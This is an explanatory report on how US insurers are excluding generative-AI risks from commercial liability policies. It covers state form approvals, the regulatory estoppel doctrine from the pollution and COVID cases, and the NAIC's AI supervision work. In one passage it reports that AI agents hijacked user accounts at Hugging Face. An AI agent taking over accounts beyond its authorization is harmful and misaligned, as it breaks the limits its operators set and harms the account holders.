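Recamara (2026) reports in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* that by October 2026, brokers were urging businesses to check whether their policies still covered AI risks. Looking for an endorsement with "artificial intelligence" in the title may not be enough. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that insurers can also narrow cover through revised base forms, definitions and application questions, and that a customer may only discover this when it makes a claim. A search of state records for AI exclusions would miss many of these changes.

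The exclusion can also undermine insurance requirements in contracts. Gallagher points out that many project owners and public agencies assume a standard ISO policy gives broad protection for injury and property damage. Suppose a town hires the contractor from the earlier example to build a viewing deck in a park, and the contract requires a standard CGL policy. The contractor buys one with CG 40 47 attached. If the deck collapses because of an error in an AI-generated materials list, the contractor may have no insurance for the claim even though it appeared to meet the town's requirement, and the town could have to rely on a small builder's own money.

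Rosanes describes another case, from a white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, which sells software for investigating workplace accidents. A company uses AI to investigate an accident or plan corrective action, the output is wrong, and a worker gets hurt. An insurer might deny the claim under CG 40 47. CGL policies generally leave injuries to a company's own staff to workers' compensation, so the exclusion matters more on a building site, where the injured person may work for another firm.

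### Reasons to hold back

In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) also quotes Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, as saying that where AI is just a development of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle" from the causes of a loss. He distinguished these cases from risks that expose gaps in existing insurance products, and was unsure whether any risk was completely new.

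Studer's objection is a good one, even though Marsh has an interest in pleasing its clients. ISO's exclusion depends on someone being able to tell which injuries arose out of generative AI. That is manageable when a business uses one tool for one task, but much harder when it uses AI to write its estimates, schedules, safety notices and emails.

Doyle also mentioned "very limited claim activity to date". Insurers could see this as a reason to delay exclusions, or as the reason they cannot set a price.

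Competition gives insurers another reason to wait. The insurance litigator Alana McMullin told Jergler that some insurers may choose to cover AI for an additional premium, although she expected "rapid adoption of some version of an AI exclusion" in most types of policy. An insurer could do both by excluding AI by default and selling the cover back to customers it trusts.

Cyber insurers face pressure both to keep coverage broad and to narrow it. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026), global cyber insurance prices fell 4% in the third quarter of 2026, the thirteenth quarterly fall in a row. Insurers competing that hard are reluctant to offer the narrowest policy. But after AI agents from OpenAI hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, many insurers "really tapped their brakes", said Michelle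 Worrall of the cyber insurance firm Resilience. Worrall expects AI wordings to keep changing. An admitted insurer that wants to change a CGL exclusion usually has to file again, so an approved form is worth having even if the insurer has no immediate use for it.

### Can businesses buy the cover back?

Businesses can buy separate AI liability insurance. By May 2026 the sellers included Munich Re and the start-ups Corgi, Armilla, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker, according to PYMNTS, which cites The Information. Limits ranged from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. A small builder could afford the cheapest policy, but whether it is worth buying depends on what it covers. Fenwick warns that wording that expressly covers AI can limit coverage to listed scenarios, and describes these products as early-stage and not yet widely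 adopted.

In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a standalone AI liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes the intended buyers as businesses that deploy AI agents to act on their behalf. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that the policy pays for a business's own losses and for claims by others after an "AI Incident". Such incidents include an AI tool exceeding its authority, exposing data or producing inaccurate or unsafe output.

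This coverage would suit a shop whose AI agent sends a payment to the wrong account. It may not suit the deck contractor. A materials list with too few brackets is certainly inaccurate output, but the contractor would need to check that the policy pays for a guest's broken leg and applies to a tool that only wrote a list.

Other new products are less like the coverage that CG 40 47 removes. *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the insurer Beazley added two AI endorsements in September. One covers the cost of voluntarily shutting down a system and the other covers regulatory penalties, so neither is designed to pay an injured guest.

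By the end of July 2026, Trades Coverage had found no admitted insurer offering contractors a replacement for the lost cover. Rosanes contrasts this with cyber risk, for which businesses could already buy separate insurance when ISO addressed it in the standard CGL policy. Cowbell has launched a policy, but sells it on a non-admitted basis. A contractor who replaces lost CGL cover with a non-admitted policy usually gives up state review of the wording and guaranty fund protection.

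Large companies have more options. Fenwick suggests captives, insurers that companies set up to insure themselves. A captive can pay when each of a company's ordinary policies has a different AI exclusion and none of them pays. Another existing policy might also cover the loss. Jones Day (2026) gives the example of an AI logistics platform that fails and disrupts a supply chain, a loss that cyber or property insurance may cover. However, PYMNTS reports that insurers are also moving to cap AI losses in cyber policies.

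### What a court does with an approved form

If the contractor's insurer refuses to pay, the contractor can sue, and a judge will decide what CG 40 47 means even though the state approved the form. The judge considers whether, under the wording, the broken leg "arose out of" generative AI, and normally resolves a real ambiguity against the insurer. Approval mainly helps the insurer by preventing the contractor from arguing that the insurer had no permission to use the form.

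Policyholders may also argue that an exclusion makes their cover illusory, meaning that it takes away nearly everything the policy appears to provide. PYMNTS cites Policyholder Pulse's warning that AI exclusions could have this effect for some businesses. The argument looks weak for the deck contractor, because the policy would still pay if a visitor tripped over a toolbox. An advertising agency that drafts everything with generative AI has a better case. If its policy includes CG 40 48, the exclusion could apply to most of the defamation and copied-advertisement claims the agency is likely to face, even though the policy still lists those harms as covered. The insurer could still point out that the exclusion doesn't affect the agency's Coverage A.

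A third argument, *regulatory estoppel*, is based on the filing as well as the policy. Under this doctrine, a court holds an insurer to what the insurer, or an organisation acting for it, told regulators about a form when seeking approval. Ordinary estoppel would not help, because it usually requires the policyholder to have relied on the statement, and hardly any customer reads a form filing before buying insurance.

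### The pollution exclusion in New Jersey

The doctrine comes from *Morton Intern. v. General Acc. Ins*, a 1993 decision by the Supreme Court of New Jersey. Morton International had inherited liability for a mercury-processing plant whose operators had polluted Berry's Creek in New Jersey for more than forty years. It sought payment from insurers that had sold general liability policies to the plant's earlier owners.

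Many of those policies contained the standard pollution exclusion of the 1970s, which removed coverage for pollution unless the discharge was "sudden and accidental". The insurers argued that "sudden" meant abrupt and that the exclusion therefore applied to decades of gradual discharge. The court largely agreed on that meaning but refused to enforce the clause as written because of how the industry had described it to regulators.

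In May 1970 the Insurance Rating Board, a forerunner of ISO, told New Jersey's insurance department in a short memorandum that existing policies already excluded most pollution because the damage was expected or intended. The Board wrote that the new clause "clarifies this situation so as to avoid any question of intent". The court called the claim about existing policies "simply untrue". When the industry revised the standard policy in 1966, another rating body had told the same department that the revision removed any suggestion that an injury had to be sudden.

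Regulators in other states had asked about the change and got similar answers. The Kansas commissioner asked the board to confirm that the existing policy covered pollution, and the board replied that in its opinion the policy did not. The board told Georgia's regulator that the clause would mean "no change" for the vast majority of risks. West Virginia's commissioner approved the exclusion only to the extent that it was a "mere" clarification.

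The court reasoned that businesses had to take the standard policy or go without, so the regulators' review was virtually the only time anyone with opposing interests could bargain over the clause. It therefore gave the exclusion the meaning regulators would reasonably have taken from the memorandum. Under that reading, the exclusion barred coverage only if the policyholder had intentionally discharged a known pollutant. The court added that if the industry had been candid, regulators would have had to consider a cut in premiums.

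This narrower reading was of limited use to Morton. Two lower courts had already found that the plant's operators intended the environmental damage.

New Jersey's Supreme Court went further in 2005, in a case about a later and broader pollution exclusion. A policyholder faced injury claims over fumes from floor sealant, and its insurer argued that the fumes were pollution. The court limited the exclusion to traditional environmental pollution, as Law Journal Newsletters' *Case Briefs* (2005) reports. The court again referred to what regulators could reasonably have expected. An AI exclusion is open to a similar dispute because it also names a hazard in broad terms that, read literally, could apply to much of everyday business.

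### Most other courts refused to follow

Aylward (2020) writes in *GOING VIRAL* that "state after state" rejected the argument. Aylward is a lawyer on the insurers' side of these disputes, but the article cites more than a dozen decisions in support. Courts mainly reasoned that they should not look at outside evidence of what a policy means if its wording is clear, and that a policyholder who never knew about the filing cannot have relied on it.

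Aylward's list includes Connecticut, one of the three states with the most reported AI exclusion approvals. In 2002, the Connecticut Supreme Court described regulatory estoppel as another attempt to bring in outside evidence about a term that was already clear. The list also includes a federal decision from Florida but no Maryland case, so it is unclear what a Maryland court would do.

Pennsylvania came closest to following New Jersey. In 2001 its Supreme Court voted 3–2 to let a policyholder pursue the estoppel argument, and suggested that the industry's statements to regulators might also show how insurers understood the policy's wording. Courts in Wisconsin and West Virginia had earlier used the 1970 filings to help interpret the pollution exclusion. This use is more modest than estoppel because the filing only helps a judge interpret unclear wording and doesn't override clear wording.

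Policyholders raised the argument again during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2006, after the SARS outbreak, ISO had filed an exclusion for losses caused by viruses in commercial property policies. It told regulators that such policies "have not been a source of recovery" for contamination by disease-causing agents. When governments closed businesses in 2020, a catering company in Pennsylvania sued its insurer, arguing that ISO's statement was false because courts had already found that some such losses were covered, and that insurers had reduced coverage without reducing the price. The consumer group United Policyholders supported regulatory estoppel in the appeal (*1 S.A.N.T., Inc. v. Berkshire Hathaway, et al*, 2021).

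Courts were mostly unreceptive to regulatory estoppel. *Taking the Longshot*, from CLM, an association for claims professionals, mentions a federal court that refused to recognise the doctrine. In *AFM Mattress Company, LLC v. Motorists Commercial Mutual Insurance Co* (2022), the owner of 52 mattress stores accused its insurer of misleading Illinois regulators about the virus exclusion. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the insurer and held that Illinois does not recognise regulatory estoppel.

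Policyholders also lost in New Jersey, but for a different reason. In *Mac Property* (2022), a state appeals court called the argument "futile" because the insurers' reading of the exclusion matched what ISO had told regulators, as the law firm Riker Danzig explains. The New Jersey Appellate Division followed that decision in a later case about almost identical policies.

The virus cases show the limits of *Morton*. In 1970 the industry told regulators that little would change, but insurers later argued in court that a great deal had. ISO, by contrast, told regulators in 2006 that it wanted to keep virus losses out of property policies, and insurers later took the same position in court. Policyholders may have been right that ISO's account of the older policies was too convenient, but their argument failed even in New Jersey because regulators knew what the new exclusion was for.

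### What this means for explanations filed with AI exclusions

An insurer that describes its AI exclusion broadly and plainly to a regulator faces little risk from regulatory estoppel. AIG's known statement to Illinois, that generative AI is a "wide-ranging technology", is consistent with a broad reading of an exclusion. A policyholder's estoppel argument based on that statement would probably fail, especially in Illinois, given the mattress case.

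Insurers face more risk if they tell a state that the exclusion is narrow and later argue that it is broad. The table applies the cases to three invented explanations that an insurer might file with CG 40 47. The outcomes are only predictions.

| What the insurer tells the state | What it later argues | In New Jersey | In Connecticut or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form excludes any injury connected with generative AI | The deck claim is excluded | The argument probably fails, as in *Mac Property* | The court relies on the policy wording |
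| The form only clarifies that CGL policies never covered generative AI | The deck claim is excluded | Uncertain, because both the 1970 and 2006 filings made claims like this | The court relies on the policy wording |
| The form applies only to systems that create content, such as chatbots | A factory camera's "pass" verdict is a "response", so the claim is excluded | The policyholder has a strong argument | The explanation may help if the court finds "responses" ambiguous |

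The middle row matters because PropertyCasualty360 similarly described the ISO forms as a way to "clarify this intent". Neither a trade publication's description nor a remark Verisk made to a reporter would bind an insurer. A policyholder's lawyer would want the explanatory memorandum that ISO filed with the state, but the published accounts of the AI exclusions do not quote one.

In New Jersey, ISO's statements about CG 40 47 could bind an insurer that adopted it, because *Morton* treated the rating board as the insurers' agent. Aylward describes a 2010 case in which a federal appeals court found the industry's statements irrelevant, partly because they concerned a different pollution exclusion. ISO's explanation of "generative artificial intelligence" would therefore be of little help to a policyholder disputing Berkley's exclusion, which uses the insurer's own wording.

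How much evidence a policyholder can find also depends on the state's filing rules. Maryland's required statement of purpose gives a policyholder something to compare with the insurer's later position, while Florida's certificate may not. A more serious problem arises when a form takes effect under a deemer provision or on the insurer's own certification. The court in *Morton* assumed that regulators had weighed the clause on the public's behalf and been misled, but if nobody at the department read the filing, it is hard to say what the regulator understood.

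### Has any court ruled on an AI exclusion?

The legal and trade commentary published by early December 2026 mentions no ruling on an AI exclusion. In the *Insurance Journal* issue dated 7 December, Lyons still writes about "the coming coverage fights", and Big "I" reports that the Insuraviews presenters had also expected litigation over the definitions. A trial judge could still have decided a case in an unpublished order, which only a search of court dockets would show.

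Courts are unlikely to have decided many cases yet, because the ISO forms took effect in January 2026 and a dispute over one reaches court only after an injury, a claim and a refusal. The pollution exclusion reached New Jersey's regulators in 1970. The first ruling on it in that state came in 1975, and *Morton* followed in 1993.

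## What do the approvals show about how states oversee AI risk?

State insurance departments supervise the AI that insurers use themselves, for example to price policies or handle claims. They also review policy wording, including wording that determines whether insurers will pay for harm caused by their customers' AI. Since 2023 the states have created a bulletin, a questionnaire and a pilot programme to help them supervise insurers' use of AI. But when reviewing policy wording about AI, the three states with the most reported approvals appear to have relied on the rules they apply to any business policy.

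The deck contractor from the earlier example could be affected by both. If the contractor's insurer used a model to set premiums and the model treated some customers unfairly, regulators in many states could ask how the insurer had tested it. If the insurer attached CG 40 47 and then refused to pay for the guest's broken leg, asking about the insurer's software would not help the contractor, because the refusal would be based on the policy's wording.

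### How states supervise insurers' own AI

On 4 December 2023, the NAIC adopted its model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state's regulator can issue as its own, with changes. The bulletin explains how the regulator reads existing law, so it does not need a vote in the legislature. According to Carrier Management (2023), it aims for the decisions insurers make with AI to be accurate and to comply with laws on unfair trade practices. It also sets out which documents a department may request from insurers in an investigation.

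The NAIC's list shows that twenty states and the District of Columbia adopted the bulletin in 2024, four more states did so in 2025, and no others did between January and 1 May 2026. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own guidance. Florida, one of the three states with the most AI exclusion approvals, is in neither group.

Connecticut added an annual certification that the NAIC's text does not require, as the law firm Day Pitney (2024) points out. The Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) described its version as a way to encourage innovation while putting consumer protection first.

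*Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (Hilton, 2025) reports that regulators disagree about whether to draft a model law. A model law would bind insurers more firmly than a bulletin, but state legislatures would have to pass it.

Regulators have also surveyed insurers about AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) summarises four NAIC surveys made between 2021 and 2025. In these surveys, 88% of car insurers, 84% of health insurers, 70% of homeowners insurers and 58% of life insurers were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it. None of the surveys covered commercial liability insurance, the market where insurers are excluding AI. Cole and colleagues suggest that insurers should report on their AI systems in a supplement to their annual statements.

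### The pilot in twelve states

The largest of these projects is a questionnaire that the NAIC first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states began testing it on 2 March 2026. *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* (Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues, 2026) lists them as California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. All three states that lead the list of AI exclusion approvals are taking part.

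The questionnaire has four parts. In the first, an insurer counts its AI systems, and a regulator who sees little risk in the answers can stop there. The other three cover how the company governs its AI, the details of its high-risk models, and the data those models use. The pilot focuses on insurers based in each participating state, and on systems that could seriously harm consumers or the insurer's finances.

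Under the NAIC's (2026) draft from the end of August, an insurer counts its models separately for each part of its business, from marketing and underwriting to claims and reinsurance. The insurer also counts generative and agentic models (agentic ones can act on their own) separately from other machine learning and from generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique. Regulators evidently expect insurers to be able to tell generative models from the other kinds. ISO's exclusion makes this distinction harder for customers because its definition of generative AI includes systems that create "responses".

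Some states added the questionnaire to an examination they had already planned, while others sent it to insurers on its own. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) warns insurers that participation could be mandatory in some states, because regulators are relying on their power to examine companies. Insurers had not welcomed the plan, as the headline of InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (2025) indicates.

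The NAIC's public updates through August covered the pilot's progress but included no findings about insurers, such as how many AI systems they reported or whether any had harmed customers. In July, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026), some states had not sent any inquiries because they were waiting for scheduled examinations. Regulators had learned that several definitions needed tightening, including "materiality", which determines how large an effect must be before an insurer reports it. In August, Nicole Crockett, Florida's representative, called the pilot effective and credited the collaboration between states. Insurers' answers are confidential under each state's rules, so the public may never see much more than totals.

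In mid-September, late in the pilot, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was broadening the scope. The NAIC planned two rounds of public comment in the autumn before considering a final version at its meeting in Dallas on 14–17 November. It is unclear whether members voted on it there.

### Newer rules in Washington, Connecticut and California

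Washington has added questions about AI to the filing process itself. Since 1 May 2026, an insurer that files a new rate or form there through SERFF has had to disclose whether it used AI to create or review the filing. If it did, it must name the system and briefly describe its effect. RegEd's *Insurance Regulatory Roundup* (2026) calls Washington the first state to require this. (RegEd sells compliance software, so it has an interest in drawing attention to new rules.)

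An insurer that files CG 40 47 in Washington must therefore disclose whether it used a chatbot to help write its explanation of the form. RegEd notes that the new questions do not change the standards for reviewing rates or forms, so the insurer does not have to provide any more information than before about the businesses that will lose cover.

In early December 2026, Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of the AI that insurers use in underwriting and claims. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that insurers would also need a way to halt unauthorised AI actions.

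Regulators had discussed controls like these at an NAIC working group in August. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates the financial strength of insurers, told them that an insurer using agentic AI should test its permissions, log its actions and be able to shut it down and return to a safe state. Joshua Hershman, Connecticut's commissioner, asked how regulators should distinguish between levels of governance. Imsirovic answered that the distinction depends more on what is at stake than on the type of AI. A narrow tool that processes endorsements needs less oversight than one that pays claims.

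California is treating AI as a threat to insurers' finances. Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reports that the state's rules will require insurers to assess how AI, climate change, cyber threats and other risks could affect them financially. Such a rule may favour exclusions, since an insurer that excludes AI claims has less to lose from them. The department responsible for keeping insurers solvent also reviews the policies they sell, and those two duties can conflict on AI.

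### Do regulators have anything similar for exclusions?

None of these measures is designed to find out whether businesses still have insurance for the AI they use. An early version of the questionnaire, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation*, came slightly closer because it listed "product review" and "form filing" among the kinds of review it would supplement. The corresponding statement of intent in the August draft names only market conduct and financial work. Like the August draft, though, the early version was about insurers' own systems. It could have helped a reviewer ask how an insurer's AI had produced a form, but not how an AI exclusion would affect customers.

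The filing guidance from Connecticut, Florida and Maryland does not address AI exclusions. Other states, legislators or the NAIC's other committees may have addressed them, and a department may also have an unpublished desk rule.

Regulators have ways to investigate whether people can get insurance, and in 2026 they used two of them for other kinds of cover. One is a data call, which requires insurers to report figures from their own records. RegEd describes a nationwide data call on homeowners insurance, announced in the spring, that covers 2018 to 2025. Insurers had until 15 June to report premiums, claims, cancellations, non-renewals and coverage limits by ZIP code, and regulators expect to publish a report in early 2027.

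Regulators could use a similar data call for general liability to find out how many policies carry an AI exclusion, which kinds of business have one, and how many claims insurers have refused because of it. This would provide the number that even Verisk could not give in July. But if regulators announced the data call in spring 2027 and kept to the same timetable, the results would not come out until early 2028, two years after the first exclusions took effect.

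The other method is a market study. Insurance Journal's *Connecticut Seeks Consultant to Explore Nonprofit Liability Insurance Options* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Connecticut department was looking for a consultant to study the liability insurance market for nonprofits and suggest ways to improve it. Connecticut is therefore willing to examine whether a group of customers can buy adequate liability cover, but it does so separately from form review, and form reviewers do not have to wait for the results.

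### The terrorism exclusions of 2001 and 2002

States faced a similar wave of exclusions after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, were dropping terrorism from the contracts they renewed that winter, which left insurers to carry the risk alone. ISO wrote terrorism exclusions for commercial policies and filed them with the states. By early 2002, 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude terrorism, though New York and California were among those that had not.

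This case seems similar to the AI episode, in that one body drafted the wording and most states accepted it. It also shows that a state can refuse an ISO exclusion even when most others have approved it.

But New York and California had a legal argument against terrorism exclusions in 2002 that they would not have against CG 40 47. Both states set minimum terms for fire insurance, so an insurer would generally have to pay for a fire even if a terrorist started it. States do not usually set minimum terms for a CGL policy, so a reviewer who thinks an AI exclusion goes too far has to rely on the general tests, such as whether the wording is misleading.

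ISO's terrorism exclusions were also narrower because they generally applied only to large attacks, so a small bombing would normally still have been covered. For property insurance, insured damage across the industry had to exceed $25 million. The liability version could also apply if at least 50 people died or were seriously injured. Attacks with nuclear, biological or chemical materials could be excluded whatever their size.

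The generative AI exclusions have no threshold, so they can apply to a single broken leg. The best argument for them is Kevin Kalinich's warning that one mistake could lead to thousands of claims, but this gives little reason to exclude a single injury, which insurers can absorb. Imsirovic raised a similar concern about insurers' own AI, telling regulators that if many companies depend on the same provider, a single weakness can affect them all at once. These concerns support an exclusion limited to simultaneous losses, and ISO had already written one for terrorism.

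Suppose an AI exclusion applied only if a fault in one model caused more than $100 million of insured losses nationwide. The contractor's insurer would pay for the guest's leg injury if the tool had left brackets out of only one materials list, but the exclusion could apply if the same fault had weakened thousands of decks.

A threshold would be harder to use for AI than for terrorism. Everyone knows when a large attack has happened, but a fault in a model might cause scattered injuries over several years before anyone connected them. The contractor would need a decision on the guest's claim long before the total was known. An insurer could pay the early claims and refuse the later ones, but then two contractors with the same faulty list would be treated differently because their decks collapsed on different dates. Still, refusing both contractors' claims under an exclusion is not obviously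 fairer.

In November 2002, Congress overrode the states' decisions on terrorism exclusions. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act required insurers to offer terrorism cover and cancelled existing exclusions, along with state approvals of them, for losses that the act covered. An insurer could reinstate an exclusion if the customer agreed in writing or did not pay the extra premium.

AI exclusions are less likely to prompt such a quick response. Lenders often require terrorism insurance for large buildings, so property owners noticed in 2002 as soon as they could not get it. A small contractor could have CG 40 47 in its policy for years without noticing, so complaints will probably come only as individual claims are refused.

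### Should reviewers check only that the wording is clear?

Many people in the industry would say that reviewers should check that an exclusion is lawful and understandable, and leave the rest to insurers and customers. Most states' legal tests are already close to this. A reviewer with a one-page form and a short explanation cannot work out what AI cover should cost or how many insurers will keep offering it. If the wording is clear, an insurer that leaves out the exclusion can advertise that, and brokers can send clients to it. One carrier reportedly withdrew its AI exclusions after brokers objected, without a regulator stepping in.

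Customers can only choose between clauses they know about, and much of the market takes its wording from ISO. State review is part of the justification for letting competitors share a clause, so it seems reasonable to expect reviewers to do more than check the form number.

However, a review for clarity can be rigorous. In states that can refuse ambiguous wording, a reviewer could insist that ISO drop "responses" from its definition. The contractor would still lose cover for the faulty estimate, but a factory with an inspection camera would know whether the exclusion applied to it.

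### Should they consider whether businesses can still get cover?

The guest with the broken leg did not choose the contractor's insurance and had no chance to read the policy. Liability insurance protects injured people as well as the businesses that buy it, so regulators have good reason to consider what happens after an exclusion takes effect. In the first half of 2026, no admitted insurer appeared to offer contractors replacement coverage.

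Insurers have two good answers. First, a regulator can refuse an exclusion but usually cannot make an insurer accept a customer. If Joe Lam is right that underwriters may turn down businesses whose AI risk they cannot exclude, the contractor could end up without cover even for a slip on a wet floor. Second, separate AI insurance, like cyber insurance before it, will develop only if standard policies leave it something to cover. Few businesses have a reason to pay for a second policy while their standard one covers AI without mentioning it.

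Replacement cover is less reassuring when it arrives after the exclusion. A business whose policy renewed with an AI exclusion in January 2026 could not use the AI policy that Cowbell launched in November. States could reduce this gap by allowing an exclusion only if the insurer also offers to sell the excluded cover, as Congress did for terrorism. A reviewer probably cannot impose that condition under the ordinary tests for a policy form, so it would take a new law. People who want regulators to consider whether replacement cover is available therefore have a stronger case to make to legislators than to insurance departments.

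In the meantime, a department could study the market without delaying any filings. It would at least learn whether the exclusions had left many businesses uninsured.

### Should insurers reward careful use of AI?

An insurer could cover AI for customers who manage it well, and exclude it or charge more for the rest. This would give businesses a reason to be careful, which a blanket exclusion does not. A contractor who has a carpenter check every AI-written list is less likely to build a weak deck than one who does not, but CG 40 47 applies equally to both. The Insuraviews presenters expected some exclusions to develop this way.

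As a starting point, insurers could ask customers a short version of the basic questions in the NAIC's questionnaire. These cover which AI systems a company uses, what they affect and who checks the results. Liability insurers in the pilot states may already have had to answer such questions about themselves.

The answers are also hard to judge. Imsirovic told regulators that two insurers can have the same written AI policy and very different practices. When asked about governance, companies most consistently tell him that there is a human in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversation and has not seen much documentation. If a rating agency struggles to get written evidence from large financial companies, an underwriter is unlikely to get much from a builder with six employees.

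A customer's answers can also go out of date before the policy expires. Imsirovic cited work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models did 59% better on multistep cyberattack tests when researchers gave them ten times as much computing budget, without retraining them. The institute also reviewed more than 177,000 tools built for AI agents and found that tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter of usage to 65% in 16 months. A business could keep the same model all year and still end up with a riskier system because someone gave it access to the payment software.

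These problems are easier to manage for large customers, whose insurers can afford to audit them. For a small contractor, a realistic policy would probably set a single condition, such as having a qualified person approve AI-written plans. After an accident, there could still be a dispute about whether that person had really looked at the plans, but the contractor would have a chance of being paid.

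### Would stricter review drive business to surplus lines?

Insurers can warn that a state that refuses AI exclusions will push customers out of the regulated market. An admitted insurer that cannot exclude AI may decline the risk, and a surplus lines insurer may then accept it with an exclusion that no state regulator has reviewed. The customer would still have the exclusion and would also lose guaranty fund protection. A regulator who refused CG 40 47 to protect small businesses could therefore leave some of them worse off.

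This is a serious objection for companies that build or sell AI products, because insurers already have reason to worry about them. It is weaker for the deck contractor, because an insurer that turned away every builder who had used a chatbot for an estimate would lose a lot of ordinary business over a risk that has so far produced few claims. States also generally limit when a broker can use a surplus lines insurer, often by requiring a search for an admitted one first. As long as some admitted insurers still wanted to insure builders, most small contractors would probably stay with them.

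The warning applies much less to a request for clearer wording. An insurer that has to replace "content or responses" with "content" keeps most of its exclusion, so it would be unlikely to stop insuring a state's contractors over the change.
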